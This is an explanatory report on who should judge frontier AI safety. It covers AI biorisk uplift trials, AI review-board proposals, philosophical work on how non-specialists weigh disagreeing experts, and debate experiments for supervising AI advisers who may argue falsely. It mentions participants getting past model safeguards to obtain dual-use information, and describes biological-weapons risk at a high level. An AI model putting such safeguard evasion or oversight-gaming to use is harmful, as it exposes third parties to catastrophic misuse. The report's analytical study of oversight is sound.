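# Expert judgement and institutional review of safety in advanced AI development

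## What a safety judgement involves and where the case for expert review comes from

A safety judgement is a conclusion about whether the risk of a project is acceptable. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make such judgements at several stages. Before training a model, they have to forecast what it will be able to do. Before using it internally, they have to decide whether their own staff may work with it, and with what access to the company's systems. Before releasing it, they have to decide whether to give outsiders access, and on what terms. Some of these decisions are easier to undo than others. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, but a company that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cannot recall the copies.

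People disagree about who should decide whether advanced AI development is safe. One proposal, about fifteen years old, is to give the decision to a panel of experts, much as universities send medical experiments to an ethics board. This is called institutional review, which means assessment by a standing body with defined membership, procedures and powers. The body may be able to forbid work or only to advise on it. Whether institutional review is a good idea depends a lot on what a safety judgement involves and how much of it experts are good at.

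### Whether to release a model: one case

Suppose a developer has finished a model that might help someone with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. To decide whether to release it, the developer must establish what the model can do and how it behaves, estimate how likely harm is, and decide how much risk to accept. In practice these judgements get mixed. When Anthropic assessed its Claude model Sonnet 5, it called the model's help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make chemical or biological weapons "limited", and said it was uncertain about people who already have expertise. "Limited" is partly a finding about the model and partly an opinion about how much help is too much.

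The factual findings look like the easy part of a safety judgement. Developers long relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A prominent example, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

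A trial in a real laboratory had a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus. Half could use the best models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Neither group received protocols, and both had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a relatively safe virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

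The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, so the models may still have helped. The researchers' pooled estimate is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the headline result, because there were only nine full successes. A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, as summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models often gave wrong advice. Participants were therefore held back by bad advice as well as by a lack of manual skill, and a model that gives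 better advice could help them more.

Models have since improved. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that Anthropic found in tests that its 2026 model Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", meaning a real improvement on what that person could do without it. A model's behaviour matters as well as its knowledge, since a developer can train it to refuse or put filters in front of it. But in the experiment Zhang reported, 89.6% of participants said that, despite the safeguards, they had little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses.

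Specialists can settle much of this, but no single specialty covers all of it. A virologist knows which laboratory steps are hard, someone else must know how to get the best performance out of a model, and a statistician must judge how strong the evidence from nine successes is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had a researcher help run the trial, puts the work at over a year for a team of four and the cost at $1.9 million. But companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

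Estimating the risk is harder. The expected extra harm from a release is roughly the number of people who will seriously try to cause harm, times the increase in each person's chance of success due to the model, times the damage a success would do. In an invented example, if ten people try each year and the model raises each one's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the release adds one successful attack per thousand years. If a thousand people try each year, it adds one per decade.

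The laboratory trial is evidence about only part of the change in the chance of success, because a person who can produce a fairly harmless virus still has to get hold of a dangerous one, grow it and spread it. There is also very little data on how many people will try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, and that the people who want to commit one seldom have the skill. AI might give them that skill, but there is no past case from which to estimate how fast.

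Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* gives some evidence of worrying use. It describes five cases, from a September 2026 company report, in which work with Claude could have supported weapons development. They include a grant application linked to a military research institute, a researcher planning bird flu experiments, and a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. None of the people in these three cases was a novice, so they differ from the group studied in the best available trial. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run. Specialists can narrow the range of a risk estimate like this one, but they probably can't settle it, because a virologist has no special knowledge of how many people want to commit mass murder.

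Measurement alone cannot settle how much risk to accept. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology query to a less capable model, including harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, which helps people who want to understand a lab result or learn some biology. If the filter only got better at distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones, nobody accepted any extra risk. But if it now lets through a few dangerous questions that the old filter would have stopped, somebody decided that the benefit was worth the risk. Specialists can measure how often the filter blocks harmless questions and how often it misses dangerous ones, but they can't determine from this how many medical questions it is worth blocking to prevent one attack per thousand years. Most of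 the people who would suffer the attack also don't work at the company. Somebody has to set the number, and a panel used to thinking about small probabilities may set it more consistently than a legislature would. That would be a reason to delegate the decision to the panel, but it would still be a political decision.

### Knowing a field and predicting in it

In this report, an expert is a person with specialist knowledge of the question. A credential is a formal mark of expertise, such as a degree, a licence or a post. A non-specialist is anyone who cannot check the technical evidence directly, which includes most legislators, judges and board members. These terms do not describe how accurate a person's judgements are. Assessing accuracy requires a record of predictions, and the usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example,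 about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance will happen. A superforecaster is a generalist whom researchers have selected for a record of accurate short-term predictions, whatever the subject.

Before the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict its outcome, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. METR reports that the result surprised most people in both groups, and Active Site adds that many experts had expected the AI to help more. So most of the forecasters were wrong, whether they knew the biology or had a proven record of forecasting. But one question isn't enough to measure calibration, because a forecaster who gave the actual result a 20% chance may have been perfectly calibrated.

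The Forecasting Research Institute found that the respondents' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range once they had seen the result and each other's forecasts. The estimates may also have become more accurate, but this is hard to check because there has been no series of AI-assisted attacks to score them against.

### Who may judge

The developer judges first because it has the model and the test results. It also has a great deal of money at stake. An evaluator tests a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, as Active Site and METR did. An auditor, an outside party, checks whether the developer's safety claims are accurate and its controls work. A regulator can order changes or forbid a release where the law gives it that power. Courts usually become involved after someone has suffered harm or contested an order, and they hear experts chosen by the opposing sides.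 The public bears most of the risk and influences decisions mainly through elections and legislation.

These roles overlap. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is putting in £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so two of the companies whose models are at issue may supply two thirds of the money.

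### From medical ethics boards to AI review boards

The call for review boards goes back to a 2011 conference paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published as Yampolskiy (2013) in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems in any domain. Yampolskiy argued that societies already restrict experiments that may injure their subjects and have moratoriums on technologies that may devastate humankind. He thought both precedents applied to AGI research, since an AGI might itself be able to suffer and might drive humanity extinct. He therefore proposed boards like those in medicine, in which a team of AI experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned an ordinary system with a limited domain or might lead to AGI. Proposals that might lead to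 AGI would lose funding or face a partial or complete ban, with an exception for work on safety.

An expanded version, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), adds supervision alone as a milder option and cites two precedents. Institutional review boards have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s and, according to Yampolskiy and Fox, have proven able to regulate it despite weak enforcement powers. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) and ruled out certain experiments. Scientists have largely kept to the rules since. The paper covers both precedents in two short paragraphs and gives no figures for the harm they prevented, so they are better evidence that scientists will tolerate review than that review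 works.

The sorting step has become much less useful. Yampolskiy counted a system as domain-specific if nobody could switch it to another domain without redesigning it. A chess computer, for example, cannot sort mail. By that test, every frontier model of 2026 would be restricted, because the same model writes software and answers questions about viruses. A board today would have to judge how dangerous each proposal is, which is much harder than sorting proposals into two groups.

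Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy took up the idea again in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey* (2015), alongside related proposals. The American judge Richard Posner had suggested a federal board with power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson had proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate a technology once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern. The survey also lists objections to regulation, including that nobody can draw a clear line between narrow and general AI, that one uncooperative country could undo the scheme, that lobbyists would distort the rules, and that developers who thought the danger imaginary would do only what the law literally required. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation, but were unsure which kind. They also observe that experts disagree so widely about when AGI will arrive that expertise does not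 seem to help, and that if experts are unreliable on this, everyone else probably is too.

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) tries to explain how to build a review board, which none of the above does. Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, compared the American committees that review research on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA. She chose the last of these, the biosafety committees, as the best model because they deal with the most uncertain science. They grew out of the moratorium that biologists imposed on themselves in the mid-1970s. They sort organisms into four risk groups, apply more scrutiny to the more dangerous ones, and until 2019 could refer the hardest cases to a national committee.

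Jordan's version for AI keeps the four groups, with game software at the bottom and a self-replicating superintelligence at the top. Teaching demonstrations would need no review, and the riskiest projects would need both a local and a federal committee. A local committee would have at least seven members, including one from outside the institution. It would answer narrow questions about the risk and type of harm from a specific project, and would stay out of disputes about the overall value of AI research. Jordan also acknowledges the hazards of review: slow and costly procedure, committees stacked with like-minded members, capture by powerful interests, too little money or authority to investigate, and no proper route of appeal.

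The case of the novice with the virus does not fit this scheme very well. Jordan defines her risk groups mostly by how a system affects its users' independence and capacity to decide, whereas the danger here falls on third parties. The case would have to come under her provision for dual-use research, work that others could turn to harm, which she would rather leave to the federal committee. Much of the American system she describes also depends on public money for its leverage, and a frontier developer that pays for its own research has no federal grant to lose. The laboratory trial needed approval from an institutional review board and a biosafety committee, as Active Site records, but no comparable body in the United States had to approve the release of the models that the participants used.

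### The argument as premises

Neither Yampolskiy nor Jordan sets the case out step by step, but it seems to need something like this:

1. Non-specialists cannot assess advanced AI projects for themselves.
2. Experts can.
3. A review body can identify the right experts.
4. The body will act on their judgement.
5. The benefits of review exceed its costs.

So decisions about whether such projects go ahead should rest with a review body.

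Evidence bears on every premise of the case for expert review. Legislators will not rerun laboratory trials, but that alone does not show that non-specialists cannot judge safety claims, since they may still be able to tell which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The claim that experts can assess the projects is plausible for factual findings, doubtful for risk estimates, and does not apply to deciding how much risk is acceptable. If experts cannot estimate the risks, skill at finding the right experts will not fix that part of the argument.

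Identifying the right experts is easy if credentials track accuracy. Otherwise it is hard, because someone has to check how accurate each expert's past judgements were. Whether a review body acts on good advice depends on who appoints it, who pays for it and what happens to members who say no. The balance of benefits and harms depends on the body's powers. Bad advice is fairly easy to ignore, whereas a veto can stop a dangerous model but can also delay one that would have helped develop a vaccine.

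The case for expert review requires experts to estimate risk better than whoever would otherwise decide, which at present is usually the developer. Experts could meet that standard even if their estimates were not very accurate.

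## How non-specialists can decide which experts to believe

Legislators and judges usually hear from several experts who disagree, and they have to decide whom to believe without being able to check the evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard version of this problem in *Experts* (2001). A novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that he trusts enough to use, and he will not become an expert before he has to decide. Two people who claim expertise tell him opposite things. Goldman asks whether the novice can have a good reason to believe one of them over the other.

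Goldman disagrees with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had said that trust in experts is blind because a layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman thinks a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may have reasons of his own for thinking that they are good. A juror who did not see a crime, for example, can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman is only moderately hopeful about how often novices can do this with experts, and AI is a hard case.

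In a hypothetical dispute, a committee of legislators must decide whether to let a company publish the weights of a new model. A researcher employed by the company testifies that the model would give someone trying to make a weapon almost no help, while a researcher from a safety nonprofit says it would help a great deal. Both have doctorates in machine learning. Nearly everyone who knows the model well has a stake in the answer, and there has never been an attack that would show who is right.

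### What the committee can look at

Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of them (including their credentials), the experts' own interests and biases, and their track records.

The committee cannot check most of the arguments, because the premises are technical, but it can watch how the two researchers answer each other. If the nonprofit researcher answers every point the company researcher makes, and he never answers hers, that is some sign that she knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, but admits that quick, smooth answers may only show that a witness was coached well. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more critical and expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

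Some bad behaviour is still easy to spot without knowing any biology. Suppose the company researcher cites the headline result of the laboratory trial with novices, and the nonprofit researcher replies that the AI group did better at nearly all the intermediate steps. If the company researcher then just repeats the headline result, he is guilty of what Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, calls dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to it. If he instead says that the trial was too small for the difference in intermediate steps to mean much, he has responded, but the committee needs a statistician to tell it whether the response is any good.

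These two witnesses have the same credentials, so credentials cannot help a non-specialist choose between them. Even when credentials differ, they may not be relevant to the question. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that a person with a credential in one field may present it as evidence of expertise in another, and that non-experts often cannot tell the fields apart. A doctorate in machine learning, for example, is weak evidence that someone knows which step in making a weapon would stop an amateur. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in a field that is not their own, and nearly everyone who assesses a question about AI and biological weapons does this on some part of it. Seniority is of limited help, since status is only weakly linked to accuracy.

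Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may not be due to bias, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But the gap is still large, and it would be strange for the committee to ignore that one of its witnesses works for the company.

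The nonprofit researcher has interests too. Her employer raises money from people who worry about AI, and she may have built her reputation on warnings. Guerrero argues that almost all experts have something to disclose if prestige and influence count as well as money. Disclosure can show that one witness has more reason to mislead than the other, but not that either is reliable. It is also unclear whether a financial interest in AI leads people to overstate or understate its dangers. A company that calls its model dangerously capable is admitting a risk but also advertising the model. Statements that clearly go against the speaker's interest are probably the most useful to the committee. If the company researcher said that publishing the weights would be a mistake, the committee would have reason to believe him because of his job.

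A bias that a whole field shares is harder to deal with, because everyone the committee might consult has it. Goldman gives the example of a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its evidence to attract funding. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, or to judge the accusation if a rival field made it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is one. A novice can therefore check an expert's predictions without understanding how the expert made them. The novice can then extend some trust to people whom a proven expert has trained or recommends.

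Judging experts by their past predictions works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the nonprofit researcher puts the chance of an attack with the model at 1% a year, and the company researcher puts it at 0.01%. Five years without an attack are 95% likely if she is right and 99.95% likely if he is right. A legislator who began with equal confidence in the two estimates should be only about 51% confident in his after five years without an attack. The committee could also look at their predictions about other things, such as how a model would score on a test or how a laboratory trial would turn out. That record is useful, but skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting attacks.

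Experts may disagree about an outcome even after it has happened. Levy's example is the 2008 recession, which researchers have linked to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. But there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. If specialists cannot agree on how many people a past event killed, a novice will struggle to judge who predicted it well. Levy also suspects that when track records are easy to interpret, people will already have used them to settle the dispute, so the disputes that last are those where track records don't help.

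A record of honesty differs from a record of accuracy, and Guerrero thinks one ideally needs both. The committee can ask whether the company has made misleading statements about its safeguards before, or whether the nonprofit researcher has cited studies that do not support her claims. Such information is patchy, but a non-specialist can often understand it when it exists.

### What agreement between experts is worth

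The committee might also consider how many AI researchers agree with the nonprofit researcher. If most do, that seems like a good reason to believe her, though how good depends on how they came to agree.

An expert who affirms 80% of true claims of some kind and 20% of false ones is four times as likely to affirm a true claim as a false one. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the expert's endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that such a claim is true by four. If the claim was initially as likely to be true as false, its odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, the odds rise to 16:1, a probability of 0.94.

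Now suppose the second expert copies the first expert half of the time and works independently the other half. If the claim is true and the first expert has affirmed it, the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the claim is false and the first expert has wrongly affirmed it, the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second expert's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, raising them from 4:1 to 6:1. If the second expert always copied the first, their agreement would leave the odds at 4:1.

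| Second expert | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.94 |
| Copies half the time | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Pure follower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Goldman states the condition in general terms. Write H for the claim, X(H) for the first expert's belief in it and Y(H) for the second expert's. The second expert adds something only if

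P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

When one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman calls an expert who fails this condition a non-discriminating reflector. A slavish disciple fails it, but so does someone who agrees with the first expert 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true.

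A minority can therefore have the better evidence. Suppose ten researchers believe a claim, nine of them only because the tenth does, while two others have independently concluded that it is false. All twelve are as reliable as the expert above. The ten together multiply the odds in favour by four and the two dissenters multiply the odds against by sixteen, which leaves the claim with a probability of 0.20. In AI, much of the evidence about a model comes from the company that made it. If twenty researchers have all read the same company test and believed it, the committee has closer to one opinion than twenty. It can at least ask each researcher whether they ran their own tests.

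The philosopher David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that an opinion carries no extra weight if it depends entirely on another, and offers a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of people who hold a view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with his example of a weather forecaster. Suppose that several sensible people believe whatever a certain forecaster says about tomorrow. They know little about the weather, but they know the forecaster's track record. Their choice to follow this forecaster rather than another is evidence that the forecaster is good, and therefore evidence about tomorrow's weather. Coady calls this ability to recognise experts meta-expertise.

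Coady seems to be right that a follower can add something, but there is a limit to how much. Suppose a legislator thinks a researcher is equally likely to be as good as the expert above or no better than a coin toss. The researcher's word then raises the probability of a claim from 0.50 to 0.65. A colleague never examines the claim, but endorses nine in ten statements by good researchers and only one in ten by useless ones. Her endorsement raises the probability to 0.77. More such colleagues, however good they are at spotting talent, cannot raise it above 0.80, because they are vouching for the researcher without checking the evidence, and 0.80 is what the probability would be if the legislator knew he was good. In Goldman's calculation the committee already knows the first expert's reliability, so a pure follower's endorsement adds nothing.

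Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science because climate scientists can tell who in their field is competent. Their agreement is therefore a strong reason for belief, even if most of them rely on a few colleagues. The argument is less persuasive for AI risk, because recognising a good forecaster requires having seen some forecasts come true or fail, and few forecasts of catastrophes have been tested in this way. Even if AI researchers are excellent judges of who can train a model, they may be poor judges of who can estimate the chance of a biological attack.

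Non-specialists may also struggle to tell whether experts are relying on one another too much. Levy points out that scientists have to do this all the time. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and drops whole lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. Most of this reliance is healthy, and the amount that is healthy differs between fields. People who reject climate science call it groupthink, and showing that they are wrong takes knowledge of the field. The committee can find out that twenty researchers relied on one company's test, but it may not be able to tell whether they were foolish to do so.

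### Can ordinary citizens do this?

Anderson is much more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the Web can judge which scientists to trust and whether they agree. Her method first ranks people by expertise. From lowest to highest, the ranks are laypeople, people with a science degree or a professional degree in a distant field, scientists with doctorates in other fields, scientists trained in the field itself, those who do research in it, those whose work other experts build on, and the field's leaders. She gives most weight to the top three. People should then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or misleading use of statistics, and for signs that a scientist avoids criticism, such as refusing to share data or going to the press before going to other experts. Finally, they should look for a consensus in literature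 reviews, surveys of experts and statements by scientific academies.

Anderson tests this on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple search and pages prominently linked from them. The Wikipedia article on global warming led her to a survey of published papers, in which 75% endorsed or assumed the view that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. She concludes that Americans who doubt the consensus can find it but are not inclined to, and she blames the media, social segregation by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with one's values.

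This is a good demonstration, but climate science is an easy case because it has a large peer-reviewed literature to survey. AI companies publish much of their safety testing themselves, without peer review, and they hold back the details of tests that involve weapons. By Anderson's criteria this looks like avoiding criticism. She does allow for scientists who have a good reason not to share data, and not wanting to publish instructions for making a virus is a very good reason. But a company could also use that reason to hide an embarrassing result. The committee would have to judge whether the secrecy is justified in each case, and it couldn't do that with a simple search.

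Guerrero thinks that philosophers have underestimated the problem of experts who have interests of their own. Someone can be an expert and still not tell us what they actually believe. Anderson's ladder helps us identify experts but does very little to show whether they are sincere, since a leader of the field can have a reason to mislead. Guerrero also doubts that the Web is a good source on individual experts, because much of what it contains is image management. He thinks consensus offers some protection against self-interest, but only if the experts who agree do not all have the same incentives. For the committee, agreement about a model among company researchers, government testers and academics without AI funding should therefore count for a lot more than agreement among the same number of people who own shares in AI companies.

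A dispute in Ghana shows a difficulty with Anderson's method. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, researchers planned to test two vaccines in Ghana, which had no cases of the disease. The country's Food and Drugs Authority, which approves clinical trials, declared a trial of GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine safe. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, said it was not safe and objected to including children. Newspapers accused the authority of acting secretly, and a rumour spread that the trials would bring Ebola into the country. Parliament suspended the trials. It approved them five months later, but they had lost momentum and never took place.

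It was hard for a citizen to choose between the authority, which had the legal responsibility, and the academy, which had the famous members. Anderson's ladder ranks individuals, but here two institutions had each spoken as a body. Little of the information that her method needs was easy to find online, and most people were following the story on radio and television. The history of research misconduct in Africa also made suspicion fairly reasonable. This doesn't prove that her criteria would have given the wrong answer, because people had hardly any chance to apply them. But the case resembles a dispute about a new AI model more closely than climate change does, because it concerned one urgent decision about a new product, with qualified people on both sides and no time for a literature to build up.

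Levy would abandon the attempt to give novices criteria for choosing between experts. On his view, people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, while someone who thinks universities are corrupt will look for credentials elsewhere and check them just as diligently. People who deny climate change can point to a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences. A novice would need to know the science to tell which side has misplaced its trust. A novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts is therefore doing the same thing as an expert who trespasses on another field, with even less hope of success.

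This seems right about long-running disputes in which one side has money and skilled advocates. It is less clearly right about a committee that already trusts reasonably good institutions and faces a new question, and Levy accepts that a reminder to check who is paying an expert can be useful. He suggests changing novices' surroundings rather than the novices themselves. When trade grew beyond people who knew each other, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, and governments and trade associations developed other ways to vouch for quality. Levy wants something similar for knowledge, so that the signs of trustworthiness ordinary people notice match actual reliability. He admits this will be hard to do without giving somebody too much power.

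### When there is no consensus

Anderson advises suspending judgement until scientists reach a consensus. This is sensible for a citizen who is merely curious, but the committee cannot follow the advice fully, because the company will publish the weights if the committee does nothing.

Her tests for honesty and for responding to criticism still work without a consensus, and they may rule out a witness. The committee can also break the dispute into smaller questions, since experts may have a consensus on some of these even if they have none on whether the model is safe. The two researchers may well agree on what the laboratory trial found and on how the model scores on virology questions, and disagree only about how many people would try to misuse it.

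That leaves the committee with two estimates, 1% a year from the nonprofit researcher and 0.01% from the company researcher. If the committee suspends judgement and trusts both equally, it should average the estimates, but the result is not neutral. The average is about 0.5%, which is half of the nonprofit researcher's estimate and fifty times the company researcher's. A witness who gives a large enough number can therefore dominate the outcome while convincing only half of the committee. The committee should not throw out high estimates, as some may be correct, but it needs some way of testing the people who make them.

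### Experiments with advisers who may lie

Courts have long had to deal with conflicting experts. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993, the governing American test admitted scientific testimony only if its basis had gained general acceptance in the relevant field. The Supreme Court then replaced this test with a looser set of criteria, which still includes general acceptance and adds peer review. Judges therefore rely on the opinions of other experts when they decide what jurors may hear. Jurors must still choose between the experts whose testimony is admitted.

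Economists have argued that competition between experts solves this problem. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed in a model that even an unsophisticated listener will reach a fully informed decision if the two sides' interests are opposed enough. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, tested the idea with mathematics problems, where everyone can agree on the right answer, unlike in legal cases. Subjects had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, the American college entrance test. They gained 50 cents if they were right and lost 50 cents if they were wrong. The study measured their sophistication by their own SAT mathematics scores, which ranged from 450 to a perfect 800.

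A control group worked alone. The other subjects first heard from two "experts", who were fellow subjects chosen at random and shown the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every subject who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every subject who got it wrong. The other had the reverse incentive. With the usual eleven subjects, each expert could win or lose $5.50 on a problem. The subjects knew that one expert wanted them to succeed and the other wanted them to fail, but not which was which. Both experts could lie. The experts sat behind partitions while the experimenter read out their answers, so nobody could judge them by voice or manner.

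With competition alone, weaker subjects still made worse decisions than stronger ones, and subjects as a whole still did worse on hard problems than on easy ones. This is not very surprising, because when one stranger says "a" and another says "b", a subject can only tell who is honest by being able to solve the problem.

Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules in several ways:

- **Penalties.** Both experts would lose $15, $5 or $1 if they lied.
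- **Verification.** The experimenter replaced false answers with true ones before reading them out, either every time or with a 50% chance that depended on the roll of a die. In some versions an expert caught in this way also lost $1 or $2.
- **Exchange of reasons.** Each expert could give up to three reasons and respond to the other's. Subjects then read a transcript before answering.

All of these changes improved decisions, and the weaker subjects gained so much that they caught up with the stronger ones. The large penalty and certain verification were almost bound to work, because a $15 fine makes lying unprofitable and perfect verification means subjects hear only the truth. But an expert who faced a $1 fine could still make a net $4.50 by fooling all eleven subjects. Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted that weaker subjects would still lag behind with small penalties or occasional checks,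 but these measures could close the gap just as well as the larger ones.

The measures were less successful with hard problems. Some raised performance on hard problems to the level of easy ones, but others did not. After an exchange of reasons, for example, subjects still did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones. This fits Goldman's worry about technical premises, because a reason why an answer is correct only helps someone who can tell whether it is a good reason.

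The result partly answers Levy and supports his suggestion that reformers should work on the surroundings. People who could not do the mathematics made better choices without learning any, because they understood their advisers' incentives. Guerrero also favours aligning experts' interests with everyone else's. He gives the example of the Chinese airline officials responsible for protecting computers from the millennium bug, who were flying on one of their own planes as the year 2000 began. He warns that this approach works only if outsiders can observe the outcome, and that a badly chosen target can make things worse, as when executives whose pay depends on the share price commit fraud to raise it.

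Researchers who work on supervising AI have run related experiments in which the judge cannot see a text that the advisers have read. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human debaters argue for opposite answers to a question about a story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with neither the story nor a debate.

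These judges could rely on the quotations being genuine, an advantage the committee would lack. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than unaided judgement when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but results were mixed when both had the same information. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. Hearing two AI advisers argue helped people judge the claims more than hearing one did. It helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics, roughly as Levy would expect.

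The committee could borrow a lot from these experiments. It could make witnesses liable for false statements about what their tests found, give somebody enough access to check a random sample of those statements, and have the two researchers answer each other in writing with the underlying results attached. These measures should help with the factual part of the dispute, where somebody can look up the right answer. They would help much less with the risk estimate. If the company researcher sincerely believes that the chance of an attack is 0.01% a year, a penalty for lying will not make his estimate more accurate.

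## How well experts have estimated risk in established technologies

An honest expert can be wrong about how likely a disaster is. There have been too few AI disasters to show how often experts misjudge the risk. But engineers have estimated the risks of rockets, reactors and dams for decades, and some of these technologies have failed often enough to test the estimates.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose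 only one.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, used the simpler method of counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket and that great care might reduce the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

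The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003, or about one Shuttle every 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right for every flight, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was.

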